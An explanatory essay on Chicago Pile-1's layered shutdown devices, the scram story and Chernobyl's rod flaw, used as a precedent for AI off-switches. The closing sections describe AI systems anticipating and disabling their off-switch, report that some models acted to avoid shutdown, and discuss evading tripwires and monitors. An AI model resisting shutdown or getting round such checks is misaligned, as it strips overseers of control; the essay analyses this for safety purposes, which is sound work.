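# The shutdown devices of Chicago Pile-1 as a precedent for AI off-switches and step-by-step scaling

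## The experiment of 2 December 1942 and its dangers

Chicago Pile-1 was the world's first nuclear reactor. A team led by the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built it in November 1942 in a squash court under the stands of Stagg Field, an old football ground at the University of Chicago, and started it on the afternoon of 2 December. Its output that day peaked at about half a watt. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, wanted reactors to turn uranium into plutonium, a metal that could fuel a bomb, but nobody had yet shown that people could start a nuclear chain reaction, keep it going and stop it.

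The team had several independent ways to shut the pile down, which popular histories describe at length. Writers on AI more often cite the pile for its sharp threshold and for Fermi's foresight. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* discusses both; it is an essay on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a 2025 book that argues against building superhuman AI. Any comparison with AI, whether about switching systems off or scaling them up cautiously, depends on how fast the reaction could grow and what it would have done if nobody had stopped it.

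### Fission and the reproduction factor

When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus sometimes splits in two. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann came across this in Berlin in 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy, in the residue. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what had happened. Allardice and Trapnell's *The First Pile* (1946) puts the energy released at about 200 million electron volts per atom, some fifty million times what a carbon atom gives off when it burns.

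Fission also releases neutrons, usually two or three, which can split more nuclei. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. Suppose 1,000 nuclei split. If k is 0.99, the next generation has 990 fissions and the one after that about 980, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.01, the next two generations have 1,010 and about 1,020 fissions, and the number keeps growing until something lowers k. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself at a steady rate, and the pile is critical.

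Reaching 1 with natural uranium is hard because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Most fissions happen in the rare uranium-235, which slow neutrons split far more readily than fast ones do. Fission produces fast neutrons, so the builders needed a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow the neutrons that bounce off them.

*Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a Nuclear Pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) explains that Fermi's group chose graphite because carbon absorbs few neutrons. Water had seemed the obvious moderator because hydrogen is the lightest element, but hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons. Fermi and his colleague Leo Szilard also set the uranium in lumps at regular intervals instead of spreading it evenly. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons most readily at certain intermediate speeds, and with lumps, more of the neutrons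 pass through those speeds in the graphite, where there is no uranium to absorb them.

Even then the materials had to be extremely pure. The test piles the group built at Columbia University in 1941 would not have worked at any size, mainly because impurities in the graphite absorbed neutrons. According to Esposito and Pisanti, k first rose above 1 in August 1942, when a delivery of very pure uranium oxide brought it to 1.04.

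The value of 1.04 was for an infinite lattice. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface. A bigger pile has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so k rises as the builders add bricks and reaches 1 at the critical size.

Cadmium absorbs slow neutrons very readily and does not split, so every neutron it catches is lost to the chain reaction. Sliding a cadmium strip into the pile therefore lowers k, and pulling it out raises k.

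### What the team stacked up

The best source for the pile itself is Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the team's technical report, which the US government kept secret until late 1951. It lists 385.5 short tons of graphite, cut into about 40,000 bricks, and 46.5 tons of uranium in 19,480 lumps. About 6 tons of the uranium was metal and the other 40 or so was pressed oxide, which matches the 80,590 pounds of oxide listed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016). *If Anyone Builds It* gives a larger figure for the oxide, 41 tonnes (45 short tons).

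The builders put the metal and the best graphite at the centre, where a neutron is least likely to escape. They had planned a sphere 26 feet across, with about 75 layers of brick. They predicted from neutron counts taken during construction that the pile would become critical near the 56th layer, so they stopped at the 57th, which left the pile with a flattened top. It stood about 20 feet high in a timber frame, inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth. The tent would have let them pump out the air, whose nitrogen absorbs neutrons, but they never needed to.

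While the pile was idle, the team kept several cadmium strips in it. Fermi writes that any one of them was enough to hold k below 1. With every strip out, k was about 1.0006, so 10,000 fissions led to 10,006.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

An excess of six in ten thousand sounds negligible, but whether it is depends on how long a generation lasts. Lecture notes from West Texas A&M University give the standard formula for the number of neutrons after a time t:

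$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(k-1)t/\tau}$$

Here τ is the average time between one neutron generation and the next. In a reactor with a moderator it is about a thousandth of a second. A neutron spends nearly all of that time drifting after it has slowed down. The relaxation time, τ/(k − 1), is the time in which the intensity changes by a factor of e, about 2.7. The doubling time is about 0.69 times the relaxation time. With k at 1.01, the relaxation time is a tenth of a second, and the number of neutrons grows 22,000-fold in one second.

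For the pile's reproduction factor of 1.0006, the formula gives a relaxation time of 1.7 seconds. The intensity would double every 1.2 seconds and multiply by about four million billion in one minute, too fast for anyone to control by hand.

The pile was manageable because a few neutrons arrive late. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Frisch, 1945), a report from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, distinguishes prompt neutrons, which leave within a million-millionth of a second of the fission, from delayed neutrons, which emerge on the order of seconds later. For uranium-235, only about 0.65% of neutrons are delayed, but they lag by around thirteen seconds on average. Averaged over all the neutrons, the lag is 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, which is some 85 times the prompt generation time. Dividing by 0.0006 gives a relaxation time of a little over two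 minutes, and Fermi reports about two minutes for the actual pile.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction's growth only while the chain needs them to sustain itself. Once k exceeds 1 by about 0.65%, the prompt neutrons sustain the chain by themselves. The pile is then prompt critical, and its intensity can multiply many times over within a second. *If Anyone Builds It* emphasizes how narrow this margin is and credits Fermi with knowing not to pull the control rod any further.

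The physics is right, but the restraint came from the size of the pile rather than from the rod. Even with all its cadmium removed, the pile had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, which used up less than a tenth of the margin before prompt criticality. No movement of a rod could have made it prompt critical. That would have taken more layers, and the team had stopped about one layer past the critical size.

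### How fast the reaction grew

Published accounts disagree about the growth rate, and the differences compound quickly. For the pile with all the cadmium out, Fermi gives a doubling time of about one minute and a relaxation time of about two minutes. The second figure implies a doubling about every 83 seconds. In *If Anyone Builds It*, the intensity doubles every two minutes for 28 minutes, or fourteen times. The table applies each rate to the same 28 minutes.

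| Growth rate | Source | Growth over 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling about every minute | Fermi, all cadmium out | 2^28, about 270 million |
| Relaxation time about two minutes | Fermi, all cadmium out | e^14, about 1.2 million |
| Doubling every two minutes | If Anyone Builds It | 2^14, about 16,000 |

The popular figure may come partly from a confusion of terms. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, wrongly defines "relaxation time" as the time for the intensity to double. Anyone who applied that definition to Fermi's two minutes would get a doubling every two minutes. This explanation is a guess. A better reason not to apply Fermi's figures to 2 December is that they describe the pile with its cadmium fully withdrawn, and the intensity grows more slowly when a strip is only just past the critical position.

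For one of the strips, Fermi measured a relaxation time of about four hours at one centimetre past critical, and this time shortened in inverse proportion to the distance. On 2 December the physicist George Weil took the pile past critical by pulling the last rod out one more foot, about 30 centimetres, from a position where the neutron count had still been levelling off. If his rod behaved like the one Fermi measured, the relaxation time after that pull was no shorter than about eight minutes, and the intensity would have risen perhaps thirtyfold in 28 minutes. This check is rough because Fermi does not identify the strip and Weil may have moved the rod again.

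The run's 28-minute length is also uncertain. That figure comes from Allardice and Trapnell, two public information officers who interviewed more than a dozen of the people present and put the run at 3:25 to 3:53 p.m. A footnote in a later reprint, the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), puts the start at 3:36, based on the account of Herbert Anderson, one of the builders. This would shorten the run to 17 minutes. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five minutes.

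So the 16,000-fold rise is best treated as a popular estimate, since neither its rate nor its duration is well established. The figure that matters to anyone standing by to stop the reaction is how long the intensity took to double, and in every version that was a minute or more.

### Fire and radiation, not an atomic explosion

The pile could not have exploded like an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, explains in a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the youngest…* (2025) that the reactor ran on slow neutrons, while a bomb has to use fast ones. In a bomb, which uses nearly pure fissile material, each generation of fissions takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so an enormous amount of energy builds up before the material can fly apart. In natural uranium and graphite, each generation takes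 about a thousandth of a second. A runaway pile would have melted, burned or burst, stopping the chain reaction long before it released energy on that scale.

Frisch's experiment of January 1945 helps put the danger in proportion. His group dropped a slug of enriched uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly of the same material, which made the assembly prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second. The neutron population grew by a factor of up to a trillion. If the slug stuck at the centre, Frisch expected an inefficient explosion equal to a few ounces of high explosive, followed by radioactive fumes, even though the uranium was enriched to more than 70% uranium-235, a hundred times the natural share.

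Heat was the main danger in Chicago because the pile had no cooling system. Starting from half a watt, it would have reached a megawatt after 21 doublings, which would have taken about 20 minutes at Fermi's full rate or 40 at the commonly quoted one, if nothing slowed it. Warming might have slowed the reaction. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that designers can proportion the uranium and the moderator so that a reactor loses reactivity as it warms. In a pile without that property, the reaction would have continued until the graphite caught fire or the uranium melted. Firefighters could not have stopped the heat production with water, because the radioactive fragments left by fission keep giving off energy after the chain reaction stops. The smoke would have carried those fragments over a large city.

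The pile's radiation was a problem even in normal operation. On 12 December the team ran the pile at about 200 watts and measured 50 milliroentgens a minute beside it, compared with 0.05 on the nearest pavement of Ellis Street. Fermi did not raise the power further because he had to keep the dose outside the building well below the accepted limit.

### Why the team built it in a city

Fermi's pile was meant to be built in the Argonne Forest, a preserve well outside Chicago. Arthur Compton, who directed the University of Chicago's part of the project, had found the site. According to an article in Illinois Heritage, scientists wanted a remote location because the pile might melt down if they lost control of it. In October the construction workers there went on strike. Pure graphite was arriving sooner than expected, and the scientists believed they were racing Germany.

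Fermi told Compton that he could run the experiment safely on campus, and Compton checked the calculations. In a memoir quoted in UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, Compton writes that the power should take "some minutes" to double, which would leave ample time for adjustments. He decided to build under the stands because he expected delayed neutrons to keep the rise in power this slow.

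Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, for permission, and nobody told the mayor. Compton reasoned that Hutchins, a lawyer, could not judge the hazard for himself and would have had to refuse for the sake of the university's welfare. Compton thought that would be the wrong answer. UChicago News' *First nuclear reactor explained* notes that historians still debate whether Hutchins knew anyway.

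According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Compton made the decision without informing Groves or the S-1 Executive Committee, which oversaw the uranium work, and the news caused a brief scare when it reached them. James Conant, chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly turned white. Groves had serious misgivings and admitted that nobody knew how far the danger would reach if the pile exploded, but he let Compton go ahead.

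The court had no containment building or radiation shielding. Fermi planned to run the pile at a power too low to need cooling, and containment domes came later, with power reactors. But if his figures had been badly wrong, only a balloon-cloth tent and the walls of a grandstand would have separated the pile from the neighbourhood. In early 1943 the team took the pile apart and rebuilt it at Argonne with concrete shielding.

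## The shutdown devices, layer by layer

The pile had no containment, so the team's safety depended on being able to stop the reaction. The physicist Volney Wilson led the group that built the instruments and automatic controls. In an appendix to Fermi's technical report, the group explains that it prepared "a rather elaborate system of controls" because nobody knew how the first pile would behave. Some of those controls were electrical. Others relied on a man with a rope or a man with a bucket of chemicals.

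### The hand rod and the regulating rod

George Weil's control rod was the simplest device. It was a cadmium strip that he slid in and out by hand from the floor of the court, marked to show how many feet and inches were still inside the pile. It allowed very fine adjustments. Fermi measured a four-hour relaxation time for one strip, which implies that moving it one centimetre near the critical position changed k by only about six millionths. That strip was probably Weil's, because France's atomic energy commission (CEA), which has simulated the pile on a computer, identifies the two rods the team measured as a manual cadmium rod and a regulating rod of steel containing boron.

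Weil could also have stopped the reaction with this one strip, but he could not see the instruments from where he stood. He told Allardice and Trapnell that he had to watch Fermi every second for orders, so the speed of a shutdown depended on how quickly Fermi judged that one was needed and how quickly Weil could move the rod by hand.

The regulating rod did the same job but was motor-driven. Its core was steel with 1.5% boron, which absorbs neutrons as cadmium does. One motor drove the rod in and another drove it out, and the operator controlled both with a single knob. Wilson's group also built a circuit that moved the rod automatically to keep the intensity constant, but manual control was so easy that operators seldom used the circuit. In an emergency, the inward motor took about 20 seconds to insert the rod fully.

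### The safety rods and the SCRAM line

Two more rods, meant only for rapid insertion, stayed outside the pile while it ran. A 100-pound weight pulled on the first rod, and a catch held the rod back. The catch stayed closed only while current flowed through a solenoid, a coil that becomes a magnet when it carries current. The designers set the catch slightly off balance so that the weight and a spring both tended to open it. When the current stopped, the catch opened and the weight pulled the rod in without dragging the winding gear. This took about two seconds, though the group had hoped for less than one. The rods landed so hard that the group recommended stiffer mountings to keep the shock from disturbing the setting of the regulating rod.

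The designers had expected to pump the air out of the pile, so they put the first safety rod in a vacuum-tight steel case with remote controls. Once they knew they could leave the air in, they built a simpler second rod. The operators pulled it out and set it by hand, and either a switch at the control table or the automatic safety circuits could release it.

Wilson's group connected these devices through a circuit it called the SCRAM line. Each of three neutron detectors kept a relay, an electrically operated switch, closed. If the intensity at any detector passed a set limit, its relay opened and broke the line, which cut the current to the solenoid and started the motor that drove the regulating rod inward. A cut wire would have had the same effect. The group meant to wire any later safety device into the same line, so that it too would work by breaking the circuit.

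An interlock kept the operators from overriding a shutdown by withdrawing the first safety rod before the reaction had died down. They could not pull the rod out unless its catch engaged, and the catch would engage only when the neutron intensity was low.

Engineers call a device fail-safe if a loss of power or a broken connection causes shutdown. The first safety rod fits this definition because electricity held it out, and gravity alone would pull it in if the power failed. The regulating rod was only partly fail-safe. A break in the SCRAM line sent it in, but its motor needed power, so a blackout would have left it where it was.

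### Zip, the axe and the liquid cadmium

The emergency rod, Zip, could work without electricity. Allardice and Trapnell describe a rope that ran from one end of the rod through the pile to a heavy weight. Walter Zinn, who led one of the construction crews, pulled the rod out by hand and tied it to the balcony with a second rope. If that rope was cut or released, the weight would pull Zip into the pile.

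Zip was probably the simpler of the two safety rods in Fermi's report. Operators set both Zip and the simpler rod by hand. Zip also had a rope, which Wilson's group had ruled out for the first safety rod because it expected the pile to run hot. If Zip was the simpler rod, the automatic circuits could release it as well. The naming is inconsistent even at Argonne National Laboratory, which grew out of the Chicago project. Its *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field* describes two Zips, one that tripped automatically and one tied to the balcony rail.

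Norman Hilberry, who had handled the buying of graphite and uranium oxide, stood by with an axe to cut Zip's rope if the automatic rods failed or something unexpected happened. Argonne quotes him as saying he "felt silly as hell" because everyone knew the scientific work would be all right.

The last layer was the liquid-control squad. Harold Lichtenberger, Warren Nyer and Alvin Graves stood on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium salt solution if the rods failed mechanically. Their colleagues nicknamed them the "suicide squad". The solution would probably have ruined the pile, because cadmium left in the bricks would have kept absorbing neutrons. That would have been a serious loss, since Fermi thought that obtaining pure enough graphite and uranium had been perhaps the hardest part of the project. Every group rehearsed its part beforehand.

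### What the layers had in common

Chicago Pile-1 had several redundant shutdown devices, so that one could fail without harm. Any one cadmium strip could stop the pile, and any one of three detectors could trigger the insertion of the rods.

Redundancy is less useful if a single fault can disable every copy. A diverse system, whose devices work in different ways, is less likely to have such a shared failure. The builders worried that the wooden frame under the pile could cause one if it warped or shrank, because the graphite above it might shift and block the slots for the rods. They therefore supported that part of the pile on a pier of solid graphite. If the slots had jammed anyway, the builders could still have used the liquid cadmium, which did not need a slot.

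The layers had limited diversity, though, because every one stopped the reaction by absorbing neutrons, nearly always with cadmium. Relying on cadmium was a small risk, because the team had removed and replaced cadmium strips every day during the last stage of construction and measured the effect each time. The builders could also have lowered k by pushing a row of uranium-bearing bricks near the centre right out of the pile, but they had made the row removable for taking out samples and did not count it among the safety devices.

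The detectors were a more serious shared weakness. A chain reaction at half a watt gives no warning that a person can see or feel. *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, a newspaper article from 1952, describes the moment of success as one when no fuses burned and no lights flashed. Zinn, Hilberry and the three men on the platform all had to rely on the instruments, or on someone reading them. The team used two kinds of detector, counters and ionization chambers, but both detected neutrons with the same gas, boron trifluoride. Wilson's group also complained that the chambers' output varied too much with the mains voltage, although one of the four chambers ran on a battery. If every instrument had read low, the automatic rods would have stayed out and the men would have had no reason to act.

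### How much time the devices had

The speed of each device matters only relative to the speed of the reaction. At the pile's shortest relaxation time, about two minutes, the intensity grew by a factor of e^(t/120) in t seconds. The rod times below are measurements from Fermi's report, while the times for the men are assumptions, deliberately on the slow side.

| Device | Time to act | Growth in intensity by then |
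|---|---|---|
| Safety rods | about 2 seconds | 1.7% |
| Hilberry notices, decides and swings | 10 seconds (assumed) | 9% |
| Regulating rod | about 20 seconds | 18% |
| Squad pours the cadmium | 60 seconds (assumed) | 65% |

Even the slowest of these would have been fast enough, because a 65% rise takes a half-watt pile only to about 0.8 watts. A man with an axe was a reasonable safety device for this reaction, even allowing for some hesitation.

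The picture is very different for a pile that is well past prompt critical. Suppose k had somehow jumped to 1.02. Without the delayed 0.65%, the prompt neutrons alone would have given a reproduction factor of about 1.0134. With a thousandth of a second between generations, the relaxation time would have been

$$\frac{0.001}{0.0134} \approx 0.075\ \text{seconds}$$

and the intensity would have doubled about every twentieth of a second. Starting from half a watt, the pile would have passed a megawatt after about 1.1 seconds, with the safety rods still on their way in. By the two-second mark the formula gives growth of some 400 billion times. Heat would have ended the growth well before then. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) simply calls a system "explosive" once its prompt neutrons take k above 1. The word overstates the blast, but it is fair about the chances of stopping the reaction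 by hand.

The rods might not have been strong enough either. One strip could stop the pile because the pile's excess was only 0.0006. An excess of 0.02 is more than thirty times as large, so the one-strip rule doesn't show that one strip, or even several, could have cancelled it.

The pile would have had to be much bigger to reach a k of 1.02. Fermi estimated that the lattice's average reproduction factor, k, would have been about 1.054 if no neutrons escaped, so at the critical size the pile lost about 5% of its neutrons through the surface. That loss would have had to fall to about 3%. Leakage is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the radius, so the pile would have needed about twice its actual volume.

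Later designers made this protection a rule. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a typical operating pile had a k of only 1.01 with all its controls removed, and no single rod could change k by more than 0.002. Pulling one rod out of a critical pile by mistake would therefore use up less than a third of the margin before prompt criticality. Early measurements put the delayed share of neutrons at about 1%, which made 1.01 the edge of the safe range, but on the modern figure of 0.65%, a pile with every rod out would have been beyond that range.

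### The trip before lunch

The automatic system had an unplanned test on the day of the experiment. At 11:35 in the morning, with the safety rods out and Weil's rod adjusted, the counters were speeding up when an automatic rod slammed into the pile with a loud crash. The intensity had passed the safety circuit's limit, which the team had set too low. Fermi then sent everyone to lunch.

The pile, which had not yet become critical, and the shutdown mechanism were both working properly. A detector had registered a real rise in neutrons and the rod had gone in, with the whole team watching. Somebody had set the limit too low, which was a less serious mistake than setting it too high and took up only part of the team's morning. If they had set it too high, they would have had no such warning, because a safety device with a bad limit looks the same as a good one until the reaction reaches the level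 at which the device should act. They reset the rod at about 2:20 p.m. and carried on.

### Who stopped the pile

Accounts of the final shutdown conflict. Fermi writes in the technical report that when the power reached its peak, "the automatic safety device operated" and the safety rods went in. In Allardice and Trapnell's version, the shutdown is manual. Fermi calls out "O.K., 'Zip' in" to Zinn at 3:53 p.m., and the counters slow down.

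The technical report is the better source here. Fermi wrote it himself, and its appendix refers to the second pile as something still to come, so that part was written within a few months of the run. Allardice and Trapnell interviewed participants nearly four years later. They also had the paper chart of the neutron intensity, but it cannot settle the question. In the U.S. Department of Energy's edition of their account, the last sharp drop is labeled only as a control rod going in.

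The two versions may describe the same event. If Zip was the simpler safety rod, either Zinn or a relay could have released it. People on a crowded balcony might well have remembered Fermi's order rather than the click of a switch. Fermi could also have given the order just as the intensity reached the limit. In either version, a falling weight pulled in the rod that ended the run.

Accounts also disagree about how Zinn held Zip. Allardice and Trapnell say that he tied it to the balcony rail, while Fermi's newspaper article has him holding the rope himself, ready to let go at the first sign of trouble. Holding the rope was fail-safe in one sense, since the rod would have gone in if Zinn had fainted. Hilberry's axe had a purpose only if the rope was tied to the rail, where it would have held until somebody untied or cut it. The accounts could both be true of different times of day, as Zinn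 withdrew Zip more than once.

Accounts also differ on who stood ready to release the cadmium solution. Allardice and Trapnell name Lichtenberger, Nyer and Graves, and Nyer later confirmed his own part. At least one other participant remembered the physicist Samuel Allison above the pile, ready to release the liquid by cutting a rope with an axe. That account seems to combine two stories that became confused over the years.

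### The axe-man legend

Nuclear engineers still call an emergency shutdown a "scram". A popular explanation is that Fermi coined the word as an acronym for "safety control rod axe man", Hilberry's job on the day. Argonne repeats the story as fact, and the glossary of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once did too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported an embellished version in which Fermi doubts that his fellow physicists are strong enough and brings in a lumberjack from the Pacific Northwest.

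In the NRC's *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, concluded that the story is probably a later invention. Hilberry himself heard it only second-hand, years after the event, which would be odd if Fermi had coined the word for him. Nyer, whose squad was Hilberry's backup, told Wellock that the axe-man story was "a bunch of baloney". Nyer remembered Wilson putting together an electrical panel with a big red button when somebody asked what the button was for. Wilson said you would push it if there was a problem, and when asked what you did after that, he replied, "You scram out of here."

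This is also a recollection from decades later, and it is suspiciously neat. But Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist who was there, independently credited Wilson in her memoir with calling the safety rods "scram rods". The technical report supports both accounts. It has the word in capitals, which would suit an acronym, but uses it for Wilson's electrical circuit. The SCRAM line ran from the neutron detectors to the rods and did not depend on anyone with an axe.

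## What the precedent shows about off-switches for AI

Fermi's team had its shutdown devices ready before the pile could run, and it is natural to ask the same of people who build AI. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. The pile was new and dangerous.
2. Its builders had several independent ways of stopping it before they started it.
3. Those devices would have worked in an emergency.
4. Advanced AI resembles the pile in the ways that matter.
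5. So AI developers should have layered off-switches ready before they run dangerous systems.

An off-switch here is any way for people to stop an AI system, a training run or AI development as a whole. The argument is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Hardly anyone makes this argument using Zip or the liquid-control squad. Writers on AI who mention the pile's safety devices usually mean the control rods. In an online debate about whether to slow AI down, for example, one participant offered the rods as a model for safety researchers because Fermi had thought of them before anyone had built a reactor and they worked as designed. *If Anyone Builds It* alludes to the squad only in passing, when it considers whether a surprise could have happened too fast for a person dumping in cadmium to stop it. The reasoning is old, though. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the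 Test*, the team did not rely completely on mechanical rods because the experiment was unlike anything done before.

### How well the pile fits

The claims about the pile mostly hold up. The pile was new, and a runaway reaction could have spread radioactive smoke over Chicago. The means of stopping the reaction were also in place early. While the bricks went up, a neutron counter in the eleventh layer was connected to an alarm. Fermi writes that the builders put cadmium strips into the pile well before it reached the critical size, so that the reaction could not start by accident. Most of the devices relied on the same kind of neutron detector, so they were less independent than they look.

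The builders had prepared well for the faults they could imagine, but whether the shutdown devices would have worked depends on the emergency. The team had measured the strips' effect, and an automatic rod fell into the pile before lunch on 2 December, but nobody had to pour the cadmium solution. All the devices were fast enough for a pile whose power took a minute to double, but too slow for one far past prompt critical.

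### Understanding and "safety theater"

*If Anyone Builds It* draws a different lesson from the episode. The essay lists things a modern reader would expect at Stagg Field but would not find: inspectors, heavy rulebooks, committees, impact statements, and credentials for the people stacking uranium. High-school dropouts waiting for the draft did much of that work. The essay argues that the pile did not melt down because Fermi understood the chain reaction and had predicted what it would do, not because of "safety theater". Inspectors would not have helped much if nobody had known what was going on inside the bricks.

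As an account of that afternoon, this is right. The pile did nothing that a safety device had to correct.

The essay's list of missing precautions covers mostly paperwork and leaves out the engineering. Wilson's group did not know how the first pile would behave, so it built the safety rods and detectors in case the physicists were wrong.

When Fermi compared the finished pile with the smaller test piles, he concluded that the earlier experiments had probably put the lattices' reproduction factors 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's effective reproduction factor exceeded 1, and roughly half the margin before prompt criticality. If the team had stacked bricks to a calculated height without taking measurements on the way, the reaction would have been much faster than planned. The error did no harm because the team counted neutrons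 as it built.

The essay concedes that Fermi could have been wrong. It cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that released three times the expected energy because the designers had thought one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. An unknown effect in the pile might likewise have pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react, leaving what the essay calls a "Chicago Exclusion Zone".

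A good reply on the essay's behalf is also that the team based the devices on its knowledge of the physics. It chose cadmium because it knew that neutrons carried the reaction and that cadmium absorbed them. It could use a man with an axe because delayed neutrons gave him time to swing it. People who knew only that the bricks somehow warmed one another might have prepared the wrong safeguard, such as a fire hose.

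Still, designing an off-switch takes less understanding than Fermi had. Its designers need to know what keeps the process going and how to take that away, how to tell that something is going wrong, and roughly how long they have to act. They don't need to predict k to three decimal places. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction. Even if that is true, cutting the power is an obvious way to stop a system that runs in one building. It is harder to know when to do it and how much time there is.

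### How late the rods came

The online debate about control rods raised a similar point. The other participant asked how many months before construction Fermi's team had done the work on the rods, and guessed that more than 99% of the effort went into turning the idea into a working rod. On this view, AI researchers already have plenty of ideas for control mechanisms and must build the systems and test them to find out which ideas work.

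The first participant answered with a hypothetical in which Fermi has a vague idea for a neutron-absorbing rod, but nobody knows of a material that absorbs neutrons. While he tests one material after another, a company called DeepPile publishes better ways to purify uranium and starts building its own piles, reasoning that control mechanisms will be easier to test on piles near criticality. This doesn't help Fermi, who already knows he needs a material that absorbs neutrons and needs time to find one.

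Neither the answer nor Fermi's report gives a date for the rods, but the report contains some clues. The slots for the rods ran right through the pile, so the builders had to plan them before laying those layers. They built the simpler safety rod only after giving up the idea of pumping out the air, probably while the pile was going up and perhaps only weeks before the run.

The question was fair, since some of the hardware does seem to have come late. Wilson's group also learned only by running the pile that its detector chambers were nine times larger than they needed to be and that one type of meter gave badly distorted readings at high intensity. But the story about DeepPile describes the order of events better. The team knew that cadmium absorbed neutrons before it built anything capable of a runaway reaction, and it finished the rods before it needed them. Its later lessons came from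 a reaction slow enough to control by hand.

### The shutdown at Chernobyl

The engineers who built Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, knew far more physics than Fermi did, but the reactor's emergency shutdown could still increase its power. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, seconds after its emergency rods started to move. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the fullest explanation.

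The reactor used graphite as a moderator and water as a coolant. Each control rod had an absorbing section with a length of graphite below it, called a displacer, which kept water out of the channel when the operators pulled the rod up. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

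When the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. The lower part of the core therefore lost an absorber well before the rod's absorbing section reached it, and k rose. The absorber entering at the top did little to offset this, because the core was seven metres high and the chain reactions in its upper and lower halves were running almost independently.

The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go in. At a steady speed, the first 1.25 metres would have taken about three of those seconds. In his MIT lecture *Chernobyl*, Short says that power jumped to about a hundred times the rated level in some four seconds. The rods would have made matters worse for most of that time. When a student asked whether rods that dropped would have saved the reactor, Short was unsure, but thought it was too late by then.

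The IAEA is cautious about blaming the rods, writing that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". Boiling was also dangerous in this reactor, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. In a core that had been in service for a while, losing all the water would have raised k by four to five times the margin before prompt criticality. A failing pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off almost the same accident.

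One correction in the 1992 report is directly relevant to the argument for off-switches. In its first report, in 1986, the group said that an automatic trip linked to the turbine would have saved the reactor if the operators had not disabled it. The group withdrew that claim in 1992 because of what the rods did, since an earlier trip would have inserted the same rods.

Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes to the design, but did not make them. According to the IAEA, there was apparently a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

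Chicago's rods did not have this flaw, because they slid into empty slots and had no water to push aside. But their starting position was no better, since Fermi's safety rods waited entirely outside the pile. The IAEA's experts write that safety rods should start to reduce k substantially from their first movement, which means keeping their tips away from the edge of the core. Keeping the rods outside the pile was safe only because the reaction grew so slowly.

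Adding more layers of the same rods would not have helped at Chernobyl. The lesson for AI is that developers have to test an off-switch in the conditions in which somebody would use it, which are usually conditions that everyone tries to avoid, and then fix any problems they find.

### What would trip an AI off-switch

Neutrons drove the pile's reaction, so counting them gave a warning signal that measured the source of danger directly. The physics also gave Wilson's group a way to check its instruments. The group set a rod slightly outside the critical position, then slightly inside, and let the intensity rise and fall by itself. On a logarithmic scale, the readings should have formed a straight line. One counter's readings came close. Those from the chamber with its amplifier were well off but reproducible, which the group judged good enough for automatic control.

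Nobody has an equivalent for AI in general. Safety researchers have proposed tripwires, which shut a system down when monitoring detects dangerous behaviour or signs of dangerous reasoning. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may not know which signs to watch for or how to spot them, and that a system trying to hide would make this harder.

Narrower signals are possible. The sceptic in the control-rod debate suggested borrowing from self-driving cars, in which a simple controller can apply the brakes when the main system reports an error or stops responding. A factory robot could likewise hand over to a simple stopping program as soon as its surroundings stopped resembling its training data, for instance when it moved outdoors. This is a sensible layer of protection and, like the pile's automatic shutdown, does not depend on anyone's judgement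 in the moment. But because it detects only unfamiliar situations, it could miss a system doing a great deal of harm in a familiar one.

### Machines that can anticipate the switch

The biggest difference between the two cases is that an AI system that pursues goals might react to its off-switch, whereas uranium does not react to a man with an axe. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine told to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off, so disabling the off-switch becomes part of the task. This doesn't require a fear of death, and nearly any definite goal would have the same effect. In tests, some AI models have already acted to avoid being shut down.

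The case for layers is weaker when an AI system may try to get around its off-switch. If an off-switch has three layers that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. Apart from the shared detectors, that assumption was reasonable in Chicago, because a jammed slot did not affect whether Hilberry could cut a rope. But an AI system clever enough to get around one layer may well be clever enough to get around the other two, which moves the odds of all three failing back towards one in ten. Layers are still worth having against ordinary malfunctions and against systems too weak to defeat them.

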